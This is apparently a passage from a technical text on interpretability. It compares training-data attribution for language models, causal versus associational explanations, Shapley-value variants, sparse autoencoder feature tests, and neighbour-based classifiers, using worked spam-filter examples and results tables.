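Language models are classifiers in the sense that they choose the next word from a fixed vocabulary, and researchers have tried to trace those choices to training texts. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 365 million web passages, then gave it 5,415 factual prompts, such as one asking which country Carleton College is in.

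Chang and colleagues compared their gradient-based method, TrackStar, with two ways of searching for similar text. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Gecko compares representations from a separate network. They checked how often at least one of the top ten passages stated the fact. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer.

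| Method | Fact stated in top ten | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| Cosine of gradients | 39.3% | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

Similar text was much more likely to state the fact, but TrackStar's passages changed the prediction more. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, those known to state the fact raised the probability by 0.52%, while TrackStar's choices raised it by 0.90%. Some of TrackStar's choices look like the basis for a guess. When the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about Alemayehu G. Mariam, a political scientist in California. Perhaps the model associated the first name with Ethiopia and guessed the country's capital.

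This measure of influence favours TrackStar, because the effect of a small training step depends on how well the gradients of the passage and the query align, which is roughly what TrackStar calculates. An extra step at the end of training also differs from removing a passage and retraining, which would take far too much compute for a model of this size. If the model has already learned a fact well, training it on one more sentence stating that fact will change little, even if it originally learned the fact from such sentences.

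Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found that the same problem affects the gradient-based scores themselves. For a word to which the model gives probability p, the gradient of the usual loss is

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) · ∇(−log[p/(1 − p)])

and the factor 1 − p goes to zero as the model becomes certain of the word. In a document that states a well-learned fact, the very words that state it therefore hardly count towards the document's score.

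To test attribution methods, Yu and colleagues taught a language model invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns a certain value, so they knew which documents it had learned each fact from. TRAK identified the right document about 90% of the time when there was one per fact, but recovered fewer than 10% of them when there were 50. EK-FAC, a version of influence functions for large networks, fell from 70% to 45%. BM25 did well throughout because each function had a distinctive name, while a search by the model's last-layer representations did badly.

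Some of this decline may not be a mistake. If 50 documents teach the same fact, removing any one of them and retraining should make almost no difference, so a perfect estimate of each document's effect would be close to zero. But much of the decline was avoidable. Yu and colleagues replaced −log p with −log[p/(1 − p)], whose gradient lacks the troublesome factor, and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document. Across six methods, these two changes increased the share of correct documents that were recovered by 35 to 72 percentage points.

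The changes also helped in a retraining test on real facts. Yu and colleagues removed the highest-ranked documents, retrained the model with eight random seeds, and measured how much its factual accuracy fell. At the largest number of removals, the new loss alone increased the drop from 8% to 40% when TRAK ranked the documents. Both changes together increased it from 30% to 46% when EK-FAC ranked them. Some earlier evidence that influence is a poor guide to the sources of a fact may therefore reflect poor estimates of influence. This could apply to *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which found that influence functions did badly in most settings and attributed this partly to approximation errors.

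How well BM25 does in such comparisons depends on whether texts about the same fact use the same words. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) paraphrased their texts to reduce this overlap, and gradient-based methods then found the supporting evidence better than BM25 did. No method was best at every task in their benchmark. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) also reports a gradient-based method that outperforms BM25, Gecko and TrackStar at tracing whole sentences written by a model.

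Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, measured how much similarity and influence rankings overlap. For each of 100 prompts, they ranked 100,000 documents by similarity, using BM25, and by estimated influence, using EK-FAC. For OLMo2-1B, a small language model, the two top-100 lists had 11 documents in common on average. Unrelated rankings would share an average of 0.1, so the overlap is well above chance, but most of the documents still differ. With a cruder estimate of influence, the lists shared only one document. They did not retrain any models, so their results can't show which list is closer to the real causes.

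In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch, with and without the sentences that exhibit a certain grammatical pattern or support certain facts. One pattern was the use of words like "anymore", which normally require a negation. Leaving out the sentences that show this pattern reduced their largest model's accuracy on it from 86% to 54%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing thousands of sentences of one kind can therefore have a large effect even though removing any one of them would not.

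They also tested whether influence estimates and BM25 would recover the removed sentences, and which method did better depended on the pattern. For the choice between "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", all of BM25's top ten sentences showed the pattern, compared with at most 30% for influence estimates. This is an easy case for BM25 because the two versions differ in a single word. For the quantifiers that can follow "there are", influence estimates reached 86% and BM25 did worse.

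Facts were harder to remove. Sindlinger and colleagues took out every Wikipedia sentence they could find that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France, along with sentences that mentioned only one part if that part was not too common. After retraining, accuracy on 3,221 facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The original model answered about 660 of the facts correctly. The retrained model got 261 of these wrong but answered roughly 160 others correctly. Some of the gains may have come from removing competing answers. With "Warsaw" gone from the data, for instance, the model could choose "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic.

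Of the ten sentences with the highest estimated influence on each lost fact, 19% mentioned both parts of the fact and 66% mentioned just one. Sentences about Paris alone are far more common than sentences about Paris and France, and a model may learn from them which answers are likely in general. But Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, and the two models saw their data in different orders. Some of the facts might therefore have been lost or gained even if nothing had been removed, as with the changed labels on CIFAR-10.

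## Does the model use the features that go with its outputs?

Retraining can show that certain cases mattered, but not which features the model learned from them. A more direct approach is to count which features go with the model's own outputs. Unlike counts of true labels, these counts change when the model changes, but they can still mislead.

Filter A, for example, checks only for the word "invoice", but in the training emails, "payment" appears in every email it flags and in no others. "Payment" is therefore perfectly associated with the filter's output on the training emails, yet adding the word to an email or deleting it never changes that output.

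### Association and intervention

Let f(X) be 1 if a filter flags email X and 0 if it doesn't, and let C be 1 if the email contains a given word. A frequency count compares the emails that contain the word with those that don't:

association = E[ f(X) | C = 1 ] − E[ f(X) | C = 0 ]

where E stands for the average. An intervention compares the same emails with and without the word:

effect = E[ f(X) | do(C = 1) ] − E[ f(X) | do(C = 0) ]

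The notation do(C = 1), which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that someone sets C to 1 in every email and leaves everything else alone. For "payment", one would add the word to all 1,000 training emails and record the share that the filter flags, then delete it from all of them and do the same. The results for three filters are:

| The filter flags emails that contain | Association of "payment" | Effect of "payment" |
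|---|---|---|
| "invoice" (filter A) | 1 | 0 |
| "payment" (filter B) | 1 | 1 |
| either word | 1 | 0.82 |

The association is the same for all three. The last row also shows that the choice of intervention matters. Deleting "payment" from the 180 emails that contain both words would change nothing, because "invoice" would still be there. To see that the filter uses "payment", one has to add it to the other 820 emails.

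A formula for the gap is easy to derive if the filter adds up weights. Suppose an email's score is a if it contains "invoice", plus b if it contains "payment". The effect of "payment" on the score is b, but its association with the score is

b + a × [ P(invoice | payment) − P(invoice | no payment) ]

The two agree if the filter gives "invoice" no weight, or if "invoice" is equally common in emails with and without "payment". More generally, they agree when everything else the model uses has the same distribution in inputs with and without the feature. Randomised trials achieve this by assigning treatments by chance. Ordinary data rarely meets this condition, and statisticians call the resulting error confounding.

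An association can understate or overstate a feature's effect. If a is −3, b is 3 and the two words always occur together, the association is zero, although adding "payment" alone would raise the score by 3. Similarly, if one group of defendants has more prior convictions, the reoffending classifier will predict reoffending more often for that group even if its weight on race is zero.

### Red bars and green bars

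In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) define the causal concept effect by applying the do-formula to concepts, which are properties people can name, such as the presence of a car in a photograph. Their motivating example uses photographs in which cars and bicycles often appear together. A good classifier may recognise bicycles without relying on cars, but an explanation based on correlations could still list cars as a reason.

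Goyal and colleagues tested this with images of a single coloured bar, which a network had to classify as horizontal or vertical. 90% of the horizontal bars were red, and 90% of the vertical bars were green. The network still learned to ignore colour. When they changed only a bar's colour, the prediction stayed the same, so the causal concept effect was zero. If the two orientations were equally common and the network made no mistakes, it would have answered "vertical" for 90% of green bars and 10% of red ones, an association of 0.8 between colour and prediction.

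TCAV, an established explanation method, gave colour a score of 1.0, the highest possible. TCAV finds a direction in a layer's representation that separates images with a concept from images without it. The score is the share of images for which a small step in that direction would raise the model's output for the class. Most green bars were vertical, so a direction that separates green from red probably also separates vertical from horizontal. When colours were balanced across the classes, TCAV correctly scored colour as unimportant. Correlations in the data can therefore make TCAV's scores misleading, even though the method uses the model's representation and gradients.

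Recolouring a bar is easy, but removing a car from a photograph requires filling in whatever was behind it. Goyal and colleagues used a generative model to produce such images, and warn that this model may have learned the same correlations, so that it adds cars when it generates bicycles. Their definition also assumes that one can change a concept without changing any others, which fails for concepts that exclude one another.

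### Rewriting restaurant reviews

In *CEBaB* (2022), Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues expanded 2,299 restaurant reviews to 15,089 texts by asking crowdworkers to rewrite them so that one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) became positive, negative or unmentioned while the rest stayed the same. Five workers then labelled each text's aspects, and five gave it a star rating. For 99% of the edits, a majority agreed that the aspect had changed as intended. In one illustration, a review that praises the lobster and the decor but complains of a rude waiter gets four stars. It gets two stars when the lobster is changed from excellent to terrible.

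Abraham and colleagues trained several models, including BERT, to predict the ratings. For a model f, a review x and its edited version x′, the effect of the edit is f(x′) − f(x), a list of the changes in the probability of each rating. An explanation method has to predict this list without seeing x′. Abraham and colleagues measured its error using three distances between the predicted and actual lists. One depends only on the direction of the change, one only on its size, and the third, the Euclidean distance, on both.

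The simplest methods they compared differ mainly in how they treat the other aspects:

- The average difference is the association from the formula above. To predict what happens when the food goes from good to bad, it subtracts the model's average output for reviews with good food from its average output for reviews with bad food.
- The approximate counterfactual is another real review whose four aspects all have the labels that the edited review would have. For the lobster review, this would be one with bad food, good ambiance, bad service and no mention of noise. The predicted effect is the model's output for that review minus its output for the original.
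- A regression, called S-Learner, predicts the model's output from all four aspect labels and then changes one of them.

The table gives BERT's errors, averaged over five training runs. In the two-class version, the model only has to tell good reviews from bad ones.

| Method | Five ratings: both | Direction | Size | Two classes: both | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
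| Average difference | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Approximate counterfactual | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Regression | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.30 |

The average difference is only slightly better than a random guess at predicting the size of an effect. The approximate counterfactual is much better, and most of the more elaborate methods in the benchmark, including TCAV, did no better than it. Its only weak result is in predicting the direction of an effect when there are two classes. This may be because many edits hardly change a good-or-bad output, so the direction of the change is mostly noise.

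Besides confounding, the average difference is wrong partly because it predicts the same effect for every review, while the real effects vary. Even the correct average effect would score badly on some reviews. The benchmark doesn't separate these two sources of error. Its reference effects are also somewhat noisy, because different workers make the same change in different words.

### Matching

The approximate counterfactual is a use of near neighbours that statisticians call matching. To estimate the effect of a drug from hospital records, for example, they pair each patient who took it with a similar patient who didn't. An ordinary case-based explanation shows a case that resembles the input in every respect, which gives no indication of what would happen if one feature changed. Matching looks for a case that differs in that feature and is otherwise as similar as possible:

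effect on x ≈ f(match) − f(x)

Only the model's output for the match matters, not its label, and the match doesn't have to be a training case. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) found that averaging over several matches instead of using one improved every method they tried.

The estimate's accuracy depends on the assumptions used to decide which other features the match must share. Gat and colleagues require a causal graph for this decision, which is a diagram of which concepts influence which. The match should share any confounder, meaning a common cause of the feature and of other things in the text. Whether it should also share the feature's consequences depends on the question. For example, if a nurse's gender affects which department the nurse works in, a comparison that lets the department change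 with gender measures the total effect of gender, while one that holds the department fixed measures the direct effect.

Suitable matches also have to exist. None of the 1,000 training emails contains "payment" without "invoice", so matching emails within this set cannot show that filter A ignores "payment".

Finally, matching can balance the measured variables closely and still give a poor estimate. *Centroid-Referenced Mahalanobis Matching (CRM)* (2026) compares matching methods on a large benchmark from outside explanation research. The method that balanced the measured variables best, to within 0.002 standard deviations, had the largest estimation error. Possible reasons are that it discarded information when comparing cases and left out cases without a match.

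These assumptions limit a theorem by Gat and colleagues. They call a method order-faithful if it ranks one concept above another exactly when the first has the larger true effect. They prove that no method computed purely from observed data is order-faithful in general, because one can always add a hidden common cause that reverses the order of two effects and leaves the data unchanged. They also prove that counterfactual approximations are always order-faithful, but this proof assumes that the approximations are right on average. For matching, that requires a correct graph with no confounders missing, so a hidden common cause would bias it too.

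### When the counterfactuals follow from equations

In *LIBERTy* (2026), Toker, Calderon and colleagues replace human edits with texts generated from explicit rules. In one of their three datasets, equations with random terms determine a nurse's department, licence, seniority and experience of violence from gender, age and race. The language model GPT-4o then turns the values into a human resources interview with the nurse, using a template and some personal details for variety. To create a counterfactual, the program changes one value, recalculates everything that depends on it with the same random terms, and has GPT-4o rewrite the interview with the same template and details. The other datasets consist of medical forum posts and personal statements by job applicants.

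Toker and colleagues used these texts to test explanations of five models. The table gives the average error and how often each method correctly ranked the effects of two changes.

| Method | Error | Correct rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Matching in a representation trained for the task | 0.34 | 74% |
| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 69% |
| Matching on predicted concept labels | 0.45 | 69% |
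| Matching in a general-purpose sentence representation | 0.49 | 65% |
| Counterfactuals written by a language model | 0.55 | 49% |

The best method fine-tunes a network called DeBERTa to predict the same outcome as the explained model, and searches for matches in its representation. Its success is a little surprising, because such a representation tends to place inputs with similar predictions close together. The matches might therefore have outputs too similar to the original's, which would make effects look smaller than they are. The method did best when the explained model was another DeBERTa network, with an error of 0.16 and 88% correct rankings, compared with 0.48 and 70% for GPT-4o. So it seems to help if the search relies on the same properties of the text as the explained model does.

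The ranking of methods on LIBERTy differs from that on CEBaB, where Gat and colleagues found that counterfactuals written by a language model did better than matching. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models edit text much as people do, and that this helps them on CEBaB because people wrote its reference texts. LIBERTy also differs in measuring total effects. In one pair of interviews, changing the nurse from male to female also moves the nurse from the psychiatric department to intensive care. A language model that rewrites the text has no access to the equations behind this second change, whereas matches come from texts that are consistent with those equations.

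The total effect of a feature can be the wrong measure of whether a model uses it. In the data on job applicants, gender influences the outcome only through things like education and work experience. A classifier whose only input was education would therefore still show an effect of gender. To find out whether the classifier uses gender itself, one would have to change gender and hold education fixed.

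Researchers also use causal concept effects to check language models' explanations of their own answers. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) changes or removes concepts in a question to estimate their effects on a model's answer. It then tests whether the model's explanations mention the concepts with large effects more often than the others.

### True to the model or true to the data?

Some researchers defend explanations that give credit to features the model doesn't use. The dispute concerns Shapley values, the averages over all orders of revealing the features. Each step requires an estimate of the model's output when it is known only that the features in some set S have the values they have in x. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compare two ways to define this estimate:

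observational: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

interventional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

The observational version averages over inputs that already share the known values. The interventional version takes random inputs and replaces their values for the known features with the known values.

Suppose filter A flags an email with both words. On average it flags 18% of emails. If one reveals only that the email contains "payment", the observational estimate jumps to 100%, because every email with "payment" also contains "invoice". The interventional estimate stays at 18%, because putting "payment" into random emails doesn't affect filter A. Averaging over both orders gives:

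| | "Invoice" | "Payment" |
|---|---|---|
| Observational Shapley values | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Interventional Shapley values | 0.82 | 0 |

Filter B would get the same observational values, but its interventional values would be reversed. If the words occurred independently of each other, the two methods would give the same values.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in a health survey of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but the observational version assigned it credit because it correlates with the inputs.

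Chen and colleagues argue for being true to the model with the example of a bank that refuses a loan. The applicant wants to know what to change, and changing something the model ignores won't help. The researchers trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, an online lender, and set each applicant's features to the average one at a time, starting with those that had the largest Shapley values. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was guaranteed, and no ranking could have done better, because a feature's interventional value in a linear model is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the log odds fall when the feature is set to the average.

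The first argument for being true to the data is that interventional values depend on the model's output for impossible inputs. Filling in features from random patients could produce a pregnant man, and the model's output for such a patient may not show how it behaves on real ones. Observational values avoid this problem, and they can also reveal that a model relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature that someone deliberately left out.

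Besides, people sometimes want to understand the data rather than the model. Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional ranking because it spreads credit across the group, so a biologist choosing genes for further experiments would prefer it. However, interventional values gave a similar benefit when used with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its own weights across correlated genes.

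Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the application, and that explaining the model itself calls for the interventional version. This seems right, though an input that is missing from the training data may still be possible. The training data contains no email with "payment" but not "invoice", but a spammer could still send one. Filters A and B disagree on exactly this kind of email.

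The choice matters more when the model follows the data less closely. In the nurse data of Toker and colleagues, the total effect of age on the real outcome was 1.15, measured as the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities. Its effect on the predictions of Qwen-2.5, a small language model trained on the data, was 1.05. Its effect on those of GPT-4o, which was not trained on the data, was 0.30. An account of the data would therefore be roughly right about the effect of age on Qwen-2.5 but would greatly overstate it for GPT-4o. Even a model trained on the data can differ from it. In CEBaB, changing the service from bad to good raised people's ratings by 0.98 stars on average, but raised BERT's by 1.42.

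*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between the observational and interventional versions as a source of controversy. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) points out that the averages in the observational version are hard to estimate. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third option, in which setting one feature also changes any features that it causes. The results for linear models then depend on why the features are correlated. They match the interventional values if the features have a common cause, and the observational ones if each feature influences the other.

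### Features inside the network

Researchers can also count features that a network has formed internally. They often find these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's representation as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise.

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool that produces frequency explanations from such features. The paper's example is a network that sorts news articles into four topics. The network represents each token (a word or part of a word) by 768 numbers, which the autoencoder describes with 8 active features out of 6,144. For each feature, the tool finds the articles that activate it and calculates, for example, what percentage of them the network labels as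 sport. Users can rank the features by this percentage. One feature near the sport end of this ranking responds to match statistics.

Both the features and the labels behind these percentages come from the model. But the percentages are still associations, as Kerrigan and colleagues' wording makes clear, and the problem with "invoice" and "payment" can also occur inside a network. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a minimal example in which a layer computes two numbers that are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. The first number predicts the output perfectly, but changing it has no effect.

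One can test whether the network uses a feature by changing the feature and running the rest of the network. Ablation sets the feature to zero, and steering adds some amount of it. Guo and colleagues prove that scores based only on observed activations and outputs, including the difference between class averages, cannot in general determine the size or even the sign of the effect. Their argument is similar to the one about the two filters. Two networks can give the same outputs for every activation that occurs in the data but different outputs when the activations are moved in a new direction.

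Since researchers have the network itself, they can do better than rely on such scores. For a planned change Δ to the activations H, the average effect on the output F is approximately

E[ Δ(H) · ∇F(H) ]

where the gradient ∇F describes how strongly the output responds to a small change in each activation. This takes one backward pass through the network per input. Guo and colleagues tested the approximation on four language models, including GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, with tasks such as naming a country's language. They compared it with a linear probe, which fits a straight line to the relationship between a feature and the output across many prompts.

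They then ablated single features. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the correct sign in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe in 17–35%. The probe scored below 50% partly because it reads only the last position in the prompt. If a feature is never active there, the probe predicts no change, which counts as an error. The probe also did badly on features that a standard discovery method had selected, where the estimated effect of steering was typically only 3–5% of what the probe implied.

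In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that the discovery method ranked first barely changed this probability, while ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They picked this example after seeing the overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. A broader comparison gave similar results. On most combinations of model and task, sets of features chosen by gradient had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by the difference between class averages.

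The gradient is only a local approximation. When Guo and colleagues steered with five times a feature's maximum activation, the error was usually more than half the predicted effect. Finding the effect of a large change therefore requires making the change and measuring the output.

*ClasSAE* (2026) introduces an autoencoder trained to tie features to classes, and tests it partly by editing those features. The editing test is especially important for this design because if training makes a feature common in one class, its frequency there is even weaker evidence that the classifier uses it.

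### From a single effect to a mechanism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, connect these tests to the philosophy of science by distinguishing statistical-relevance explanations from causal-mechanistic ones. A frequency explanation shows only that X is statistically relevant to Y, meaning that P(Y | X) differs from P(Y). A causal-mechanistic explanation has to trace every step of the process from cause to effect.

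They also adopt three criteria for when a pattern of activations represents some property. Applied to the match statistics feature, the criteria would require the following:

- Information: the feature's activation makes it possible to predict whether an article contains match statistics.
- Use: removing the feature makes the network worse at recognising sports articles.
- Misrepresentation: copying the feature's activation into, say, a business article makes the network more likely to treat it as one with match statistics.

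Examples of the texts that activate a feature, like those in SAEfarer, bear on the first criterion. The other two require interventions.

Even a feature that meets all three is only one step between the input and the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. The table of 200 verdicts, one per profile, that could replace the reoffending classifier is only behaviourally faithful. It would pass every test that changes a defendant's features, because its verdicts would always match the classifier's predictions. Distinguishing the table from the classifier requires examining the steps between input and output.

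## What if the classifier itself decides by neighbours or frequencies?

Some classifiers decide by comparing an input with past cases or by adding up frequencies. For these classifiers, a case-based or frequency explanation can describe the actual steps of the decision.

A k-nearest-neighbours classifier stores its training cases, finds the k closest to a new input, and takes a vote. If each label y is +1 or −1, the prediction is the sign of

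y₁ + y₂ + … + y_k

where the sum runs over the k nearest cases. Iliana's explanation would be accurate if the classifier took such a vote among the ten identical defendants. Six of them reoffended, so the sum is 6 − 4 = 2 and the prediction is "will reoffend".

A naive Bayes classifier with two classes, c and c′, adds each feature's weight of evidence to the log of the prior odds:

score = log[P(c) / P(c′)] + Σ log[P(xᵢ | c) / P(xᵢ | c′)]

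A naive Bayes classifier predicts a class c, such as spam, if its score is positive. Its parameters are frequencies, so a reader who knows the percentage of spam overall and among the emails with each feature can work out every weight, and so the score. The same percentages would not determine the score of a logistic regression.

With a neighbour vote, it is easy to find the effect of removing a training case, because the next nearest case moves up and no retraining is needed. But we can't tell from a list of neighbours which features made them close. Naive Bayes makes it easy to calculate the effect of changing a feature. The presence of "invoice" has a weight of 1.10 and its absence has a weight of −0.25, so deleting the word lowers the log odds of spam by 1.35, whatever else the email contains. However, we can't trace a prediction to particular training cases from a table of frequencies.

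Naive Bayes counts overlapping evidence twice, and a neighbour vote on raw pixels does poorly on photographs. Several designs therefore use a neural network to compute a representation and use neighbours only for the final decision.

### Deep weighted averaging

An ordinary network ends with a layer that turns the last representation directly into class probabilities. Card, Zhang and Smith (2019), in *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers*, replace this layer with a weighted vote of all the training cases. The probability of class c is

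P(c | x) = (sum of w(h, hᵢ) over cases labelled c) / (sum of w(h, hᵢ) over all cases)

where h and hᵢ are the representations of the input and of training case i, and w(h, hᵢ) = exp(−‖h − hᵢ‖²). A case at distance 1 has a weight of 0.37 and a case at distance 2 has 0.018, so it takes about 20 of the more distant cases to outvote the nearer one. During training, the program predicts each case's label from a vote of the other cases in the same small batch and adjusts the network to improve that prediction. The network thus learns a representation suited to the vote. Each pass through the data took about 50% longer than for an ordinary network.

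Card and colleagues compared the two kinds of network on nine data sets. They also checked how often a vote of only the closest cases gives the same label as the full vote.

| Data set | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, weighted vote | Agreement, closest 1 | Closest 10 | Closest 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.851 | 0.850 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Forest cover type | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
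| Lending Club loans | 0.956 | 0.955 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.928 | 0.927 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.898 | 0.897 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Subjective sentences | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Stack Overflow questions | 0.869 | 0.866 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| IMDB film reviews | 0.905 | 0.904 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Amazon product reviews | 0.740 | 0.738 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

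The weighted vote loses almost no accuracy except on forest cover. The complete explanation of a prediction lists every training case. A shorter list settles the label only if the omitted cases couldn't change it, whatever their labels were. Card and colleagues found that such a list usually needs a substantial share of the training data. Ten cases are a good approximation on most of the data sets, but on forest cover they give a different label from the full vote 23% of the time.

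The weights show how similar the neighbours are to the input. For a question about the software Drupal, the three closest Stack Overflow questions were also about Drupal and each had a weight of 0.994. For "save data from editable division", which belongs to the category Ajax, the closest three came from three other categories and had weights of 0.214 or less, so a reader can see that the network found nothing similar. An ordinary network's probabilities can hide this. The weighted vote's probabilities can hide it too, because dividing by the total weight removes the information about distance.

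### Wrapper boxes

Card and colleagues have to train a new network. Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Wrapper Boxes*, keep an existing one and replace only its last step. They train a language model for a task as usual, run all the training texts through it, and store the representations from the layer before the output. They then fit one of three simple classifiers to these representations:

- a vote of the five nearest neighbours;
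- a decision tree, which sends each input to a leaf and predicts the most common label among the training cases there;
- L-means, which divides the training cases into as many clusters as there are classes and gives an input the majority label of the closest cluster.

In a twin system, the neighbours explain the network's prediction. Here the simple classifier makes the prediction, which may differ from the network's. Su and colleagues say their explanations are faithful to the wrapper, not to the original network.

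They used two data sets. ToxiGen has 9,900 statements written by the language model GPT-3, which people rated for toxicity. E-SNLI has about 569,000 pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The table gives each network's accuracy in percent and the change in percentage points when a wrapper makes the predictions.

| | ToxiGen: BART | DeBERTa | Flan-T5 | E-SNLI: BART | DeBERTa | Flan-T5 |
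|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 80.85 | 82.77 | 81.38 | 90.28 | 91.75 | 90.85 |
| Five neighbours | +0.74 | +0.96 | 0.00 | +0.11 | −0.77 | −0.62 |
| Decision tree | +0.32 | −0.22 | −0.10 | −0.92 | +0.18 | +0.01 |
| L-means | −0.96 | −0.53 | −0.21 | −2.82 | −0.84 | −0.12 |

With DeBERTa on ToxiGen, the neighbour vote caught 68% of the toxic statements and the tree caught 62%, compared with 74% for the original network. This difference would matter to a moderator, but it does not show in overall accuracy, which held up because the wrappers also raised fewer false alarms.

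A complete explanation consists of five training cases for the neighbour vote, but far more for the tree and the clusters. The ToxiGen tree has at most eight leaves for 6,980 training statements, so a leaf holds nearly 900 on average. The two DeBERTa clusters contain 1,800 and 5,180. Showing only a few of these cases makes the explanation easier to read but less faithful. Even with five neighbours, showing only the closest can mislead. In one example, the vote labelled a statement about government services benign, although the closest training statement was labelled harmful.

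### Which cases would have to go?

Su and colleagues also looked for a set of training cases whose removal would change a prediction, so that people could contest a decision by challenging the data behind it. For the neighbour vote, their program works as follows:

1. Rank all training cases by their distance from the input.
2. Remove the nearest case that has the predicted label.
3. Take a new vote among the five nearest cases that remain.
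4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the predicted label changes.

With two classes, this finds the smallest possible set. The label flips once the five nearest cases include three of the other class, so the program must remove all but two of the cases with the predicted label that are closer than the third opposing case. For trees and clusters, the program removes a tenth of the candidates at a time, refitting the wrapper each time, until the label flips, and then narrows down the set.

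With DeBERTa's representations, the search always succeeded for the neighbour vote, as it must if the data contain other labels. The median number of removals was 211 on ToxiGen and 77.5 on e-SNLI. The search also always succeeded for L-means, but it typically needed thousands of removals on ToxiGen and more than 140,000 on e-SNLI. For the tree, it succeeded on only 12% of ToxiGen inputs and 3% of e-SNLI inputs, because it considered only cases in the input's own leaf.

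The figure of 211 is surprisingly high for a classifier that consults five cases. For a typical ToxiGen statement, about 213 training statements with the predicted label are closer than the third statement with the other label, so anyone contesting the decision would have to discredit 211 of them. Discrediting only the five that voted would rarely change the outcome, because five more like them would take their place.

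Su and colleagues also keep the representations fixed when they remove cases, although the network learned them from the same cases. Retraining the network without the removed cases could change every distance. The search therefore gives the exact effect of removing cases from the vote, but not the effect of removing them from training.

### The choice of layer

Dong, Boström and colleagues apply nearly the same idea to images in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks* (2025), and call their method EBE-DNN. They trained an image classifier, ResNet18, froze it, and took representations from each of its 20 convolutional layers in turn. For each test image, EBE-DNN finds the k training images with the highest cosine similarity to it in the chosen layer and predicts their most common label.

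On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the vote was often more accurate than ResNet18, and the middle layers did best. On CIFAR-10, it matched ResNet18 in layers 16 and 19 but did much worse in layer 15. The number of neighbours mattered much less than the layer, and Dong and colleagues recommend ten for CIFAR-10. These comparisons somewhat favour the vote, because the best of 20 layers was picked using test results. *GraphNNK* (2026), which describes a neighbour-based classifier for graphs, also found that such a vote is sensitive to the quality of the representation. The vote generally did worse than the ordinary classifier when both used the network from the end of training instead of its best earlier version.

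The explanation also depends on the layer. For a picture of a blue car, the first layers retrieved images with similar colours, the middle layers retrieved cars with a similar front, and the last layers retrieved vehicles that sometimes looked quite different. Each list is faithful to the vote in its own layer, but ResNet18 computes all 20 layers for every prediction, so no single list explains how it processes the picture.

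### Why are the neighbours close?

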